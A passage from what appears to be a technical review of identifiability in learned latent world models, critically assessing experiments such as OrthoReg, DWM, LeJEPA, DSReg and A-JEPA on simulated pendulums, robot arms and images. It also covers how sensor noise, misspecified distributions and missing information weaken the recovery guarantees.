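The main test is a damped pendulum with three extra forces missing from the library: 0.3 cos 3θ, 0.25 exp(−θ²) and 0.15 tanh of the angular velocity. A second test uses the Duffing oscillator, which can settle into either of two resting states, but the training data come from around only one of them. The F1 score measures how well the selected terms match the true ones, and a perfect match scores 1.

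| Method | Pendulum F1 | Pendulum terms | Duffing F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation only | 0.43 ± 0.09 | 11.4 | 0.40 ± 0.05 |
| Equation and network, size penalty | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 6.8 | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
| Equation and network, OrthoReg | 0.93 ± 0.15 | 3.6 | 0.63 ± 0.05 |

For the pendulum, this is a large improvement in the form of the equation, but for the Duffing oscillator, the advantage over the size penalty is within the spread.

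The forecasting results were less favorable to OrthoReg. Within the training range, its error in the pendulum's trajectory was about twelve times that of the size penalty. On one out-of-distribution test, its error in the predicted rate of change was more than a hundred times smaller. On another, which scored whole trajectories, all three methods had a normalized error of about 1, the same as predicting zero throughout. Richter and Kilbertus describe the method as a way to keep the equation meaningful, not as a general boost to accuracy. They also report that the gains shrink under heavy noise or when the missing forces closely resemble library terms.

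Even without noise, that resemblance limits what orthogonality can recover. For slow motion, tanh of the velocity is almost equal to the velocity, which is in the library. A network orthogonal to the library can't represent that part of the force, so that part ends up in the equation as a change of 0.15 in the damping coefficient. The split is well defined, but the coefficient is not the true damping. F1 would not reveal this, because it counts terms and does not depend on their coefficients.

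Richter and Kilbertus assume that the angle and velocity are observed. Their setup has no encoder or unknown mixing function, so a high F1 is evidence about learning an equation, not about identifying latent variables.

### Separating the world from the action

*DWM* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of change in a latent world model, which predicts how actions will change the latent state. If an agent pushes a block on a slope, part of the block's motion comes from the push and part would have happened anyway. The paper defines the world effect as the expected change if the agent did nothing, and the action effect as the rest.

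During training, a second output of the predictor estimates a world part ẑʷ. The action part is the rest of the predicted next state ẑ, so ẑᵃ = ẑ − ẑʷ. One extra loss, computed with actions swapped in from other examples, encourages the world part to stay the same under different actions but differ between situations. The orthogonality loss is |cos(ẑʷ, ẑᵃ)|, which is zero when the two parts are perpendicular. After training, the extra output is not needed, and planning uses the full prediction as before.

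The world part, ẑʷ, becomes insensitive to actions. In PushT-W, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block while gravity drags it along, the variance of ẑʷ across actions was 0.2% of the full prediction's. But the definition also requires ẑʷ to match what happens when the agent does nothing. Neither extra loss makes that comparison, so ẑʷ could ignore the action and still be a poor estimate of the world effect.

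Requiring the two effects to be perpendicular is also questionable. When the agent pushes the block downhill, gravity and the push move it in the same direction, so their true effects in the latent space are parallel if the latents encode position linearly. The constraint may still help as a regularizer, but the physics does not justify it. It also does not favour any particular set of axes, since it only requires two vectors in the latent space to be perpendicular to each other.

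Adding the two losses to an existing model raised its planning success rate from 32% to 44% on PushT-W, from 60% to 70.7% on a robot arm under gravity, and from 60% to 76.7% on navigation with a constant drift. Zhang and colleagues also tested the action-swapping loss alone on PushT-W. It reached 40%, and orthogonality added the last four points. With 50 pairs of start and goal, four points is two more successes, which could easily be due to chance.

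For the robot arm, they also measured the error in predicted joint angles, which fell from 0.299 to 0.221 radians after 20 steps. This result comes closest to testing the latent state, but it shows only that the state as a whole supports better predictions of the angles.

### Which experiments tested recovery

| Experiment | Orthogonal objects | Individual latents compared with true factors? |
|---|---|---|
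| Flows of Simon and colleagues | Columns of the Jacobian | Yes, with MCC and Amari distance |
| VAEs of Simon and colleagues and Rolinek and colleagues | Columns of the Jacobian, through the noise | Yes, with disentanglement scores |
| Flows of Galperin and Köthe | Columns of the Jacobian | Partly; no unconstrained flow on the datasets with known factors |
| Orthogonal JEPA | Basis vectors of the target state | No; readout accuracy, forecasts and planning |
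| OrthoReg | Library terms and a neural network | No; terms of an equation, with the state observed |
| DWM | World and action parts of a prediction | No; sensitivity to actions, forecasts and planning |

The experiments that support recovery of individual factors all use non-temporal data and constrain the Jacobian, either directly or through a VAE's noise. The three dynamical studies constrain something other than the Jacobian, and their gains in prediction or control could occur even if every latent mixed several true variables.

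## Experiments on simulated dynamical systems with known states

Other researchers have compared the latents that dynamical models learn with the true variables, in simulations that exactly or nearly satisfy the theorems' assumptions. These tests mainly show whether ordinary training comes close to the ideal model the theorems describe. They can't show whether real systems meet the assumptions.

### Recovering the state up to a rotation

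Klindt and colleagues tested LeJEPA, which recovers Gaussian latents up to a rotation or reflection, on two latents and four invertible mixing functions:

- a spiral, which rotates each point by the angle π(z₁² + z₂²)
- a sinusoidal shear, (z₁ + sin 1.5z₂, z₂)
- a parabolic shear, (z₁, z₂ + z₁²)
- a small invertible neural network.

A four-layer encoder undid all four, up to a rotation. But success depended on λ, the weight of the term that makes the latents Gaussian (the alignment term has weight 1 − λ). In a grid of 189 runs, average linear R² was between 0.85 and 0.996 for λ from 0.001 to 0.01. It never exceeded 0.11 for λ of 0.0001 or less, because the encoder collapsed, and it was close to zero for λ = 0.5. The theorem assumes the Gaussian constraint is satisfied exactly, so it can't be used to choose λ.

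The scaling test used up to 1,024 latents and three ways of preventing collapse. SIGReg, LeJEPA's regularizer, pushes the latents towards a standard Gaussian. VICReg only makes them uncorrelated with equal variance. InfoNCE, a contrastive loss, trains the encoder to distinguish real pairs of successive observations from random ones. The table gives the average linear R² over five seeds, with a linear readout of the raw observations for comparison.

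| Latents | Raw observations | SIGReg | VICReg | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.99999 | 0.99999 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.99999 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 |
| 128 | 0.74 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.57 |
| 1,024 | 0.76 | 0.9996 | 0.9996 | 0.72 |

With 64 or more latents, InfoNCE did worse than no encoder. Klindt and colleagues attribute this to the fixed width of the function that converts distances into similarities. In high dimensions, random pairs are so far apart that the loss reaches zero and training stops. They expect tuning the width would fix the problem, so this result is not evidence against InfoNCE in general.

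The encoder in this test had the same architecture as the inverse of the mixing function, so that any failure would come from training and not from an inability to represent the inverse. This choice also made the task easier. The test used λ = 10⁻⁶, a weight at which the ordinary encoder had collapsed in the two-latent grid. The matched encoder is built from invertible layers, which make collapse harder, so the architecture probably helped the regularizer prevent it.

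These R² values don't show whether the latents are separate. With 1,024 latents, a random rotation gives an MCC of only about 0.12. Klindt and colleagues did not report MCC, and their theorem does not guarantee a high MCC.

They tested recovery from images with Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They drew pairs of joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem and rendered them as 64 × 64 images. R² was 0.67 when the correlation between successive states was 0.3, and 0.95 when the correlation was 0.9 or higher. The Gaussian process set the arm's positions instead of its physics, and the latents were the two angles without velocities. Recovery was much worse with frames from a trained controller, which break several assumptions.

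They then tested the encoders for control. They drew a straight line in latent space from a start image to a goal image, divided it into 15 steps, and replaced each point with the nearest of 10,000 rendered frames. They measured the length of the resulting path in joint angles, divided by the direct distance. Over 30 pairs of start and goal images, the best encoder trained on Gaussian data did about as well as the true angles. The test involves no actions, forces or learned transition, so "control" overstates what it measures. It shows that the latent space has nearly the right geometry, which a rotation would not change.

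### Removing the rotation

DSReg is meant to remove the rotation that LeJEPA leaves undetermined. Since rotating the latents can't change linear R², any gain in MCC comes from separating latents that the encoder had already recovered as a group.

| Benchmark in *DSReg* | Latents | Linear R² | MCC before | MCC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of eight image regions | 8 | 0.918 | 0.625 | 0.958 |
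| Eight objects, each in its own lane | 8 | 0.924 | 0.591 | 0.961 |
| 3DShapes with Gaussian factors | 6 | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.921 |

The first two benchmarks suit the method unusually well, because each latent affects its own part of the image. 3DShapes is a better test because its images come from an existing renderer, and an object's size, shape and orientation affect many of the same pixels. The sequences are still artificial, since the factors change by random Gaussian amounts between images rather than through a physical process. On a version of dSprites where the encoder's R² was only about 0.53, the MCC after rotation was 0.60.

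*DSReg* also varied the dependency footprints in tests with 8 to 128 latents, which were multiplied by a random rotation. The method was given the exact Jacobians. It recovered the latents almost perfectly when the footprints were clearly distinct, when one latent's footprint contained all the others, and when two footprints differed in a single observed variable. When two latents had identical footprints, it recovered the plane they span but not the two axes within it, as the theory predicts.

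The MCC can be misleadingly high in this last case. If the remaining rotation of two latents is random, their average MCC is 0.90, even though the method provides no information about the directions of their axes.

The problem is harder when the Jacobians have to be estimated. In a separate simulation where DSReg estimated them, the MCC was 0.85 with 128 latents and 0.82 with 2,048. The second score is still far above the roughly 0.09 expected from a random rotation of 2,048 latents.

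Older methods could not find the rotation from the latents alone. On exactly Gaussian latents with a linear R² of 1, the scores were:

| Method | MCC |
|---|---|
| No further rotation | 0.65 ± 0.03 |
| PCA | 0.62 ± 0.04 |
| Varimax | 0.64 ± 0.03 |
| FastICA | 0.64 ± 0.05 |
| DSReg | 0.90 ± 0.05 |

PCA requires unequal variances and FastICA requires non-Gaussian latents, so neither can work here. Varimax, a classical factor rotation method, looks for axes along which a few large values stand out, but an isotropic Gaussian has the same distribution along every axis. All three methods also failed on encoders trained from pixels, whose latents were not perfectly Gaussian. On those encoders, DSReg nearly matched the best rotation obtainable with labels.

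DSReg scores 0.90 rather than 1 because its L1 penalty is sometimes lower for a slightly mixed rotation than for the true latents. The average penalty was 0.18 for both, so a user can't detect this error from the size of the penalty.

### Actions that change the noise

Liu and colleagues tested action-modulated JEPA (A-JEPA), whose transition model lets actions change both the mean and the variance of each latent's next value. They simulated 5 to 10 latents, and each latent's next value depended on at most three current latents. Each action had two numbers per latent, one for its mean and one for its noise level, and stayed fixed for an episode of 2,000 steps.

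A-JEPA's Spearman MCC was between about 0.90 and 0.96, well above the scores of two other JEPA-style models, LeWM and PLDM. LeWM's squared-error loss amounts to assuming the same fixed noise in every latent, so it can't use changes in noise levels to separate them. Modelling these changes may therefore help, but LeWM was unlikely to outperform A-JEPA in this comparison.

With five latents, the theorem requires 11 suitably different actions. The MCC rose from 0.857 with five action settings to 0.959 with 50, and the gains gradually levelled off. There was no sharp threshold at 11, but an encoder with an MCC of 0.857 may still mix its latents considerably.

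Two details make it harder to credit the theorem with this success. One is the weight of the entropy term, which keeps the latents spread out. The training loss weights prediction by α and a stand-in for entropy by 1 − α, so the theorem's λ corresponds to (1 − α)/α. The theorem requires λ to be above 1, so α must be below 0.5. But the MCC was low throughout that range and peaked at α = 0.51, where λ is about 0.96. This fits the earlier objection that values of λ above 1 force the latents to be independent within each frame.

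The model also restricts each latent to depend only on itself and on latents earlier in a fixed order, and the simulated latents follow such an order too. Liu and colleagues argue that this restriction only settles the arbitrary numbering of the latents. That is true if influences run in one direction, but the restriction also excludes many mixtures. Neither LeWM nor PLDM had it. It does not suit a pendulum, whose angle and velocity affect each other.

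The order also weakens a result on Reacher. In the learned graph, the latent matched to the inner joint had an edge to the one matched to the outer joint, and Liu and colleagues interpret this direction as physically sensible. But the two latents were numbers 0 and 3 in the list, so the model could not have learned the opposite edge.

Further tests used images from existing simulators. The table gives A-JEPA's results from the runs used to choose the number of latents. PushT is again a block-pushing task, and in OGBench Cube a robot arm moves a cube. Forecast R² measures how closely the predicted latents match the encoder's output five steps later.

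| Environment | True factors scored | Learned latents | MCC | Forecast R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 2 | 6 | 0.926 | 0.973 |
| PushT | 7 | 10 | 0.620 | 0.919 |
| OGBench Cube | 7 | 14 | 0.865 | 0.999 |

A-JEPA scored higher than LeWM and PLDM in every environment, but a randomly rotated representation would also score well above zero. If ten uncorrelated latents hold all the information about a factor in randomly rotated form, the factor's largest correlation with any of them averages about 0.61, so the PushT score is weak evidence of separation. For 14 latents the average is 0.55, so the OGBench Cube result is much more convincing.

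### Parameters that matter only some of the time

Baumgartner and colleagues tested their theorem about state-dependent sparsity. The latents in this theorem are constants such as masses and damping coefficients. An encoder estimates these constants from a trajectory, and a decoder uses them and the starting state to reproduce the trajectory.

All the models had the same training objective and, within each domain, the same encoder, so they differed only in the decoder. The MLP and the ordinary transformer had no sparsity penalty, VCD learned one sparse graph for all states, and SPARTAN, a sparse transformer, learned a graph that changes with the state.

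| Domain | System | Sparsity the theory requires | Sparse models with MCC near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual particle | Two damped masses, one on a spring | One graph | VCD and SPARTAN |
| Springs | Four masses joined by six springs | One graph | VCD and SPARTAN |
| Local particle | A damped mass on a spring that goes slack near the centre | State-dependent graphs | SPARTAN |
| Bounce | Five colliding balls of different masses | State-dependent graphs | SPARTAN |

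The results over eight seeds closely matched the theory. VCD partly separated the parameters of the local particle and failed on the bouncing balls, where each connection is active only during a collision. The main exception was the ordinary transformer, which also scored highly on the bouncing balls. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that its attention mechanism favours sparse connections even without a penalty.

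All the models reconstructed held-out trajectories about equally well, so reconstruction error would not have revealed which ones had separated the parameters. SPARTAN's training uses the fact that equally accurate models can differ in this way. It first reduces reconstruction error to a target level, then removes as many connections as it can while staying below that level. Switching from a mixed to a separated representation at this stage is difficult because a trained transformer's attention tends to become rigid. A small penalty on extreme attention values prevents this rigidity.

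### Good forecasts from mixed latents

On OGBench Cube, a nonlinear decoder recovered the true state from PLDM's latents with an R² of 0.989, so the latents preserved almost all of the state. But their MCC was only 0.485, slightly below the 0.55 for a random rotation. *DSReg* provides an even closer comparison on 3DShapes, where the MCC of a single encoder rose by 0.28 with no change in R².

The two latents from the section on time show why mixing need not harm a forecast. At each step, z₁ keeps 0.9 of its value and z₂ keeps 0.5, and independent noise holds their variances at 1. The best forecast of the next step explains 81% of the variance of z₁ and 25% of that of z₂, or 53% on average. For the 45-degree blends, the transition is

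ẑ₁′ = 0.7ẑ₁ + 0.2ẑ₂ + noise, and ẑ₂′ = 0.2ẑ₁ + 0.7ẑ₂ + noise.

The best forecast explains 0.7² + 0.2² = 0.53 of the variance of each blend, so the average is the same. It stays the same at any number of steps, as long as the model can use both latents to predict each one.

If the model may use only one input for each prediction, the explained variance stays the same for the true latents but falls to 0.49 for the blends, because the model has to leave out the 0.2 terms. The gap grows when the model forecasts further ahead by feeding each prediction back in as input. After five steps, the explained variance is 0.17 for the true latents and 0.08 for the blends.

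*DSReg* measured this kind of loss with six probes covering four uses. The three simulated environments were navigation between two rooms, PushT, and a robot arm that slides a puck. The latents were the true state multiplied by a random rotation.

- *Editing.* The probe changes only the latent that differs most between a start image and a goal image, and retrieves the nearest real frame. A harder version changes two latents. The edit succeeds if the intended factors reach the goal and the others stay nearly fixed.
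- *Control.* A linear model, fitted to 64 transitions, may use only two inputs for each latent. It ranks recorded sequences of eight actions, and the simulator executes the best one.
- *Forecasting.* A similar model with one input per latent predicts five steps ahead.
- *Monitoring.* The probe replaces one factor in the next state with an implausible value and checks whether the model's prediction error reveals the change.

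DSReg improved results on all six probes in nearly every run. Its gains were smaller but consistent in similar tests on encoders trained from pixels. Control error fell from 0.63 to 0.52, and the five-step forecast R² rose from 0.74 to 0.81. The monitoring score, which measures how well altered transitions can be told from real ones, had little room to improve and rose from 0.995 to 0.999 out of 1.

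These benefits depend on limiting how many latents a model can read. A linear model that reads every latent can undo the rotation, so *DSReg* found no change in tests that used the whole latent vector. Separate latents help a user who wants to edit one factor or fit a very small model. The probe results are not evidence that a large network reading the whole state would forecast better.

### Testing the transition

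Recovery scores don't measure the accuracy of the learned transition, which is central to the method of Hızlı and colleagues. Their model estimates the starting state from the first four observations. At each later step, it estimates the process noise, uses a separate small network to compute each latent's next value, and decodes the result. They report that, in realistic synthetic settings, the model recovered the latent dynamics accurately, made accurate forecasts, and adapted quickly to new environments. They also found that linear transitions could not predict the future of complicated systems.

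Forecasts are essential for testing this method, because its noise estimate at each step uses the current observation. During training, the noise variables can carry information that the transition should have supplied, and only a penalty in the loss discourages this. A model can therefore have low reconstruction error even if its transition is poor. In a forecast, the transition has to work without future observations.

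González Laiz and colleagues tested their contrastive method on systems with linear, switching linear and nonlinear dynamics, observed through a nonlinear mixing function. Their theorem allows the recovered latents to be linear mixtures of the true ones, so these experiments test recovery of the whole state and its transition, not of individual latents.

Separate latents don't guarantee a correct transition graph either. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, a sparse version of A-JEPA had an MCC of about 0.96, but its F1 score for the edges between latents reached only about 0.70. Most of the edges it found were real, but it missed many other real edges.

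Finally, Liu and colleagues tested transfer with RoboNet, a collection of real robot videos. They trained on three types of robot and tested on two others, Franka and Sawyer, without further training. The table gives the R² of forecasts 20 steps ahead.

| Unseen robot | A-JEPA | LeWM | PLDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka | 0.91 | 0.01 | −8.7 |
| Sawyer | 0.90 | 0.52 | −13.3 |

The difference is large, but the test has no true states, and the score compares each model's forecast with its own encoding of the future frame. A latent that records the background or the lighting hardly changes within a video but differs between videos, so a model could score close to 1 by predicting no change. The result shows that A-JEPA's latents remained predictable on new robots, but not that they describe the robots' motion or that the model recovered a mechanism common to all five.

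### How the designs compare

| Method | Source of the simulator | Number of latents | Treatment of the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | Own simulations; existing renderer for Reacher | Given | Same encoder; InfoNCE setting not tuned |
| DSReg | Mostly own; existing images for 3DShapes and dSprites | Given | Same latents for all rotation methods; VAEs tuned on dSprites but not on 3DShapes |
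| A-JEPA | Own for the main test; existing environments for images | Given, or chosen from A-JEPA's scores | Same encoder and optimizer settings; no separate choice of latent number |
| SPARTAN | Own, partly based on earlier benchmarks | Given | Same objective and encoder; only the decoder differs |

In every study, the researchers chose at least some of the systems themselves, and they always knew how many latents to look for. DSReg can start from an encoder with extra latents, but it still needs the true number to determine how many directions to keep. This number may be unknown for a real system, and Baumgartner and colleagues list the need to know it among the limitations of their theory.

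Some of the studies also used the true states to choose settings. Liu and colleagues chose the number of latents for each image environment partly by A-JEPA's MCC, then gave LeWM and PLDM the same number. For Reacher, Klindt and colleagues reported the best of four regularizer weights in each condition. They found that the training loss predicts linear R², so the loss could be used to choose settings instead of the true states. However, they showed this only for runs with an R² above 0.9, and someone with unlabelled video would not know which runs those were.

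The comparison of decoders by Baumgartner and colleagues is the best controlled of these experiments because it changes only the part of the model that the theorem concerns. However, it tests the recovery of constants from observed states, rather than the recovery of a changing state from video.

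## What noise and wrong assumptions do to the guarantees

The identifiability theorems assume that the model has reached its optimum and that the world meets every condition exactly, but in practice neither is true. More data and longer training fix some of the resulting problems, but others change what even the best possible model learns.

| What goes wrong | Pendulum example | What more data and training can do |
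|---|---|---|
| Incomplete optimization | Training ends with the loss slightly too high | Remove the error |
| Sensor noise | Grainy video | Determine the model, but not the exact state in each frame |
| Noise that depends on the latents | The camera shakes more when the arm moves fast | Help only if the model allows for the shaking |
| Non-invertible mixing | A single frame, which does not show the velocity | Nothing, without other observations |
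| Wrong latent distribution | A controller keeps the arm near two positions | Nothing, because the optimum itself is wrong |
| Missing factor combinations | Large angles never occur with high velocities | Help only if the new data contain them |
| Wrong number of latents | One latent for both angle and velocity | Nothing |
| Non-orthogonal effects under an orthogonality penalty | Angle in the first frame, and velocity | Nothing, if the penalty is too strong |

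### Training that stops short of the optimum

Klindt and colleagues prove an approximate version of the LeJEPA theorem. The world is the same as before, with independent Gaussian latents that each keep a fraction ρ of their value at every step, and no sensor noise. Two numbers describe how far the encoder is from the optimum. The alignment gap δ is the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds the lowest value possible for outputs with the same total variance. The whitening error ε is the distance between the outputs' covariance matrix and the identity matrix. If the outputs have mean zero, there is an orthogonal matrix Q for which

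E‖ẑ − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)).

This error is a sum over all latents. With two latents, an encoder that always returned zero would have an error of 2.

D limits how far the encoder can depart from a linear function of the latents. At ρ = 0.9, each unit of variance in a quadratic output adds 2ρ(1 − ρ) = 0.18 more to the loss than it would in a linear output, and higher degrees add even more. An excess loss of 0.018 therefore allows at most 0.1 units of nonlinear variance. The second term of the bound concerns the encoder's linear part, whose covariance can differ from the identity by at most ε + D, so its matrix is within ε + D of an orthogonal matrix.

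The table gives the bound for δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.05.

| ρ | D | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.83 |

The bound can be nearly tight. For a single latent with ρ = 0.9 and an output that has 90% of its variance in the linear part and 10% in the quadratic part, the alignment gap is 0.018 and the whitening error is zero. The actual error is 0.103, and the bound is 0.11.

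For two latents, the bound is almost useless at ρ = 0.99, but slow latents are not necessarily harder to recover. The lowest possible loss is 0.4 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.04 at ρ = 0.99, so the same gap of 0.018 is 4.5% of the minimum in the first case and 45% in the second. If training came within 4.5% of the minimum in both cases, D would be about 0.10 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.09 at ρ = 0.99.

Someone with unlabelled video can't use the bound to verify that a model has recovered the true latents, because δ depends on the unknown ρ. An output that has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value could be a true latent in a world with ρ = 0.9, or the square of a latent in a world with ρ = 0.95, since 0.95² is about 0.9.

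Klindt and colleagues computed the bound for their simulated encoders, using the true ρ. The bound held in all but two runs, which had errors near zero, and they attribute these exceptions to sampling error. The alignment gap predicted the error much better than the whitening error did. With the strongest Gaussian regularization, the outputs were almost perfectly uncorrelated, but recovery was worst. Uncorrelated latents are therefore poor evidence of recovery, even in a world that meets every assumption.

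### Random transitions and sensor noise

If ρ were exactly 1, nothing would change between frames, and every encoder would have an alignment loss of zero. Randomness in the transition makes nonlinear functions of the latents less predictable than linear ones. The factor 2ρ(1 − ρ) in the bound measures this difference. It is zero at ρ = 1, because the transition has no randomness, and at ρ = 0, because the current frame doesn't help predict the next.

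Other theorems use transition noise differently. In the contrastive method of González Laiz and colleagues, Gaussian noise fixes distances in the latent space. In A-JEPA, noise levels that change with the action make it possible to identify the axes. In all these cases the noise changes the state itself, so its effect appears in the camera images and carries over to later states.

Sensor noise enters after the mixing function, x = g(z) + noise, and does not affect the next state. Suppose a camera shows a latent with ρ = 0.9 and variance 1, plus independent noise of variance 0.25. An encoder that sees one frame can reach an R² of at most 1/1.25 = 0.8, however much data it trains on. Optimally combining that frame with all past frames, using a Kalman filter, raises this limit to only 0.86.

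Noise can also make an encoder drop a latent. If two latents both have ρ = 0.9 and the camera adds the noise only to the second, the best estimate of the second latent from one frame has a correlation of 0.9/1.25 = 0.72 with the estimate from the next frame. The square of the first latent has a correlation of 0.81 with its next value. If the outputs only have to be uncorrelated with unit variance, the best two are therefore the first latent and its square, and the second latent is dropped. This happens whenever the noise has more than a ninth of the second latent's variance.

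The noise level can still be identifiable. In the example, the noisy signal has a variance of 1.25 and covariances of 0.9 and 0.81 with its next two values. Noise that is independent between frames affects only the variance. The ratio 0.81/0.9 gives ρ = 0.9, dividing the first covariance by ρ gives the latent's variance of 1, and the remaining 0.25 of the signal's variance must be noise.

*Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues, 2021) proves a far more general result. It models observations as a nonlinear mixture of independent latent time series, plus noise of unknown distribution. The latents are identifiable despite the noise if their dependence on their own past meets certain conditions. In the paper's main example, each latent follows linear dynamics that switch between hidden regimes. The guarantee applies to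 the model, but the noise still prevents exact recovery of the state at each moment. The guarantee also requires latents that evolve independently, unlike a pendulum's angle and velocity.

### Noise that depends on the latents

Sensor noise is harder to handle when its size or form depends on the state. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* gives the example of a chest X-ray. The latent is the state of a patient's lung cancer, and the noise is how deeply the patient breathes in, which the disease may affect. Breathing changes many parts of the image at once, so these parts remain statistically dependent even among patients with the same disease state. A camera that shakes more when the pendulum moves fast has the same effect.

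Earlier theory divides the observation into three blocks, a, b and c, and assumes they are independent given the latents. One can then use the observable distribution to build an operator (an infinite version of a matrix) whose eigenvalues are the probabilities p(b | z) of a given value of block b, one for each latent state z. States with different eigenvalues can be told apart.

If the blocks stay dependent, the operator built from the data differs from the correct one. The perturbation moves each eigenvalue by at most κP, where P bounds the perturbation's size and κ is at least 1. Suppose two latent states have eigenvalues 0.7 and 0.4, and κ = 2. If P is 0.05, each eigenvalue moves by at most 0.1, so the two cannot be confused. If P is 0.1, they may move by 0.2, and their ranges overlap. The paper proves exact recovery of the latents as a group when the perturbation is small enough compared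 with the gaps between eigenvalues. If the latents are also independent and meet a structural sparsity condition, recovery is component-wise.

As stated, the condition on the gaps is hard to meet with continuous latents. If p(b | z) changes smoothly with z, neighbouring states have almost equal eigenvalues, so the smallest gap is zero and no perturbation is small enough to meet the condition. The exact result seems better suited to distinct states, such as stages of a disease, than to continuous ones, such as the angle of a pendulum.

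When the condition fails, a second theorem bounds the distance between the learned latents and some smooth, invertible function of the true ones:

error ≤ (κP + κ̂P̂)/c.

Quantities with a hat belong to the learned model, and c is small if different latent states produce nearly the same observations. This approximate guarantee covers the latents only as a group, so even with zero error, every learned latent could mix several true ones. The paper leaves approximate component-wise recovery to future work.

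The paper's estimator is a VAE with a second encoder for the noise and a learned distribution of the noise given the latents. On synthetic data, it had the highest MCC in the exact setting and the highest R² in the approximate one. Both scores fell when the researchers made the noise independent of the latents or removed the sparsity penalty. The data had no time order, so these results do not show how well the method would work on a dynamical system.

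### Missing information and the wrong number of latents

No training objective can recover a latent if the observations contain no information about it. Liu and colleagues removed more and more observed variables from their simulation until the mixing could no longer be inverted. A-JEPA's MCC fell from 0.958 to 0.531, no better than the typical score for a random rotation of the complete state.

Missing combinations of factors can favour the wrong latents. Suppose a ball's position is recorded only inside a quarter of a ring, between 1 and 2 metres from the corner of a field. Its horizontal and vertical positions don't occur in every combination, but its distance and direction from the corner do. Changing the distance also moves the ball at right angles to the way changing the direction moves it, and both coordinates stay well behaved at the edges of the ring. A theorem that requires orthogonal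 effects and full support, such as the second proposition of Simon and colleagues, therefore excludes the Cartesian coordinates and accepts the polar ones, even if the simulator's programmer used Cartesian coordinates.

*DSReg* reports a milder test with image encoders. Some training sets had rare factors, and others had correlated pairs of factors. On balanced test data, linear R² was between 0.80 and 0.93, and the DSReg rotation still improved recovery of individual latents. Correlation only makes some combinations rare, so the result doesn't show what happens when a combination is missing.

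Klindt and colleagues leave open what happens when the number of latents is wrong, but the Gaussian world shows what to expect. Suppose there are two true latents with the same ρ and the encoder has one output. Every weighted sum of the two has the same correlation with its next value, so the loss does not determine which one the encoder returns. If there is instead one true latent and two outputs, which only have to be uncorrelated with unit variance, the second output will be the latent's square, the next most predictable function. A full Gaussian constraint rules out this pair, but no smooth encoder can turn one latent into two independent Gaussian outputs, so training can satisfy that constraint only approximately.

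Extra encoder outputs may be easier to repair than missing ones. *DSReg* tested encoders with 16 or 32 outputs on images with eight true latents. It used the estimated Jacobians to find the eight directions on which the images depended most, with the number eight supplied in advance. The recovery score was within 0.001 of the score for the best rotation fitted with labels.

### Latents with the wrong distribution

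To test their claim about Gaussian latents, Klindt and colleagues used a family of distributions with density proportional to exp(−|z|^α), up to scale. The distribution is Laplace at α = 1, Gaussian at α = 2, and close to uniform when α is large. They varied α from 1/8 to 32. Linear recovery peaked at α = 2 for all four mixing functions from their two-latent tests, as the theory predicts.

Away from the peak, VICReg failed quickly as the tails became heavier than a Gaussian's, while SIGReg still worked over a wide range. This is probably because extreme values in a heavy-tailed distribution are much larger than the transition noise and therefore easy to predict. An output that is near zero except during extreme events can then have a very low alignment loss. VICReg allows such an output if it has the required variance, but SIGReg penalizes it because its distribution is not Gaussian.

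For distributions with light tails, linear R² can be high despite the distortion. For the particle that wanders between two walls, the most predictable function, cos(πz), has an R² of 0.986 with the true position. If the regularizer instead forces the output to be exactly Gaussian, and the order of positions is preserved, R² is 0.955. A reader might conclude from these scores that recovery was linear apart from some noise.

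A second proof by Klindt and colleagues suggests that the problem is a mismatch between the regularizer's target distribution and the true distribution of the latents. The proof covers smooth, invertible encoders and very small random steps of equal size in every direction. If the encoder's outputs must have the same distribution as the true latents, whatever that distribution is, the best encoder can only rotate, reflect or shift the latents in ways that preserve it. For a Gaussian, this allows any rotation. For latents spread evenly over a square, it allows only quarter-turns and reflections that map the square onto itself, which change only the order and signs of the latents. The right non-Gaussian target would therefore identify the individual latents, but a modeller would have to know that target in advance.

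The test on states from a trained controller used 10,000 episodes of Reacher, the simulated two-joint arm. Klindt and colleagues trained LeJEPA encoders on pairs of frames 1 to 64 time steps apart. The table gives the R² for predicting each joint angle from the encoder's outputs.

| Steps between frames | Correlation over time, shoulder | Correlation over time, wrist | R², shoulder | R², wrist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
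| 1 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.915 | 0.863 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

In the other direction, the angles never explained more than 50% of the variance of the outputs. For the best encoders trained on Gaussian states, R² was 0.95 in both directions.

Non-Gaussian latents are only one possible cause. The wrist's values clustered around two positions, and 13.6% of the shoulder angles lay beyond half a turn, where the images repeat and the mixing is no longer invertible. The joints also moved at different speeds. At four steps, the wrist's correlation (0.991) is lower than the shoulder's squared correlation (0.994), so in the Gaussian theory the square of the shoulder angle would be a better output than the wrist angle. This may help explain why the wrist was almost absent from encoders trained on closely spaced frames.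 All the encoders were also scored on arm positions drawn from a Gaussian, which favours those trained on such positions.

### Weaker actions and other noise in A-JEPA

Liu and colleagues also ran their simulation with actions that changed only the mean or only the variance of the next state, whereas the A-JEPA theorem requires actions to change both. Recovery was worse at every number of latents tested. This result supports the theorem more strongly than the earlier comparison with LeWM and PLDM does, because the test removes the specific condition the proof relies on.

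Liu and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian transition noise but kept the model's Gaussian assumption. Laplace and Student-t noise made little difference, but uniform noise did more damage. They present this as a test of the wrong noise model, but uniform and Laplace noise also violate the theorem's assumption about actions, which uses the slope and curvature of each latent's log density. For uniform noise, the log density is flat wherever it is defined, so both are zero under every action. For Laplace noise, the slope can change but the curvature is zero almost everywhere, so the required matrix is not invertible. The good result with Laplace noise is therefore evidence that the assumption is stricter than necessary.

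### Errors in the estimated Jacobian

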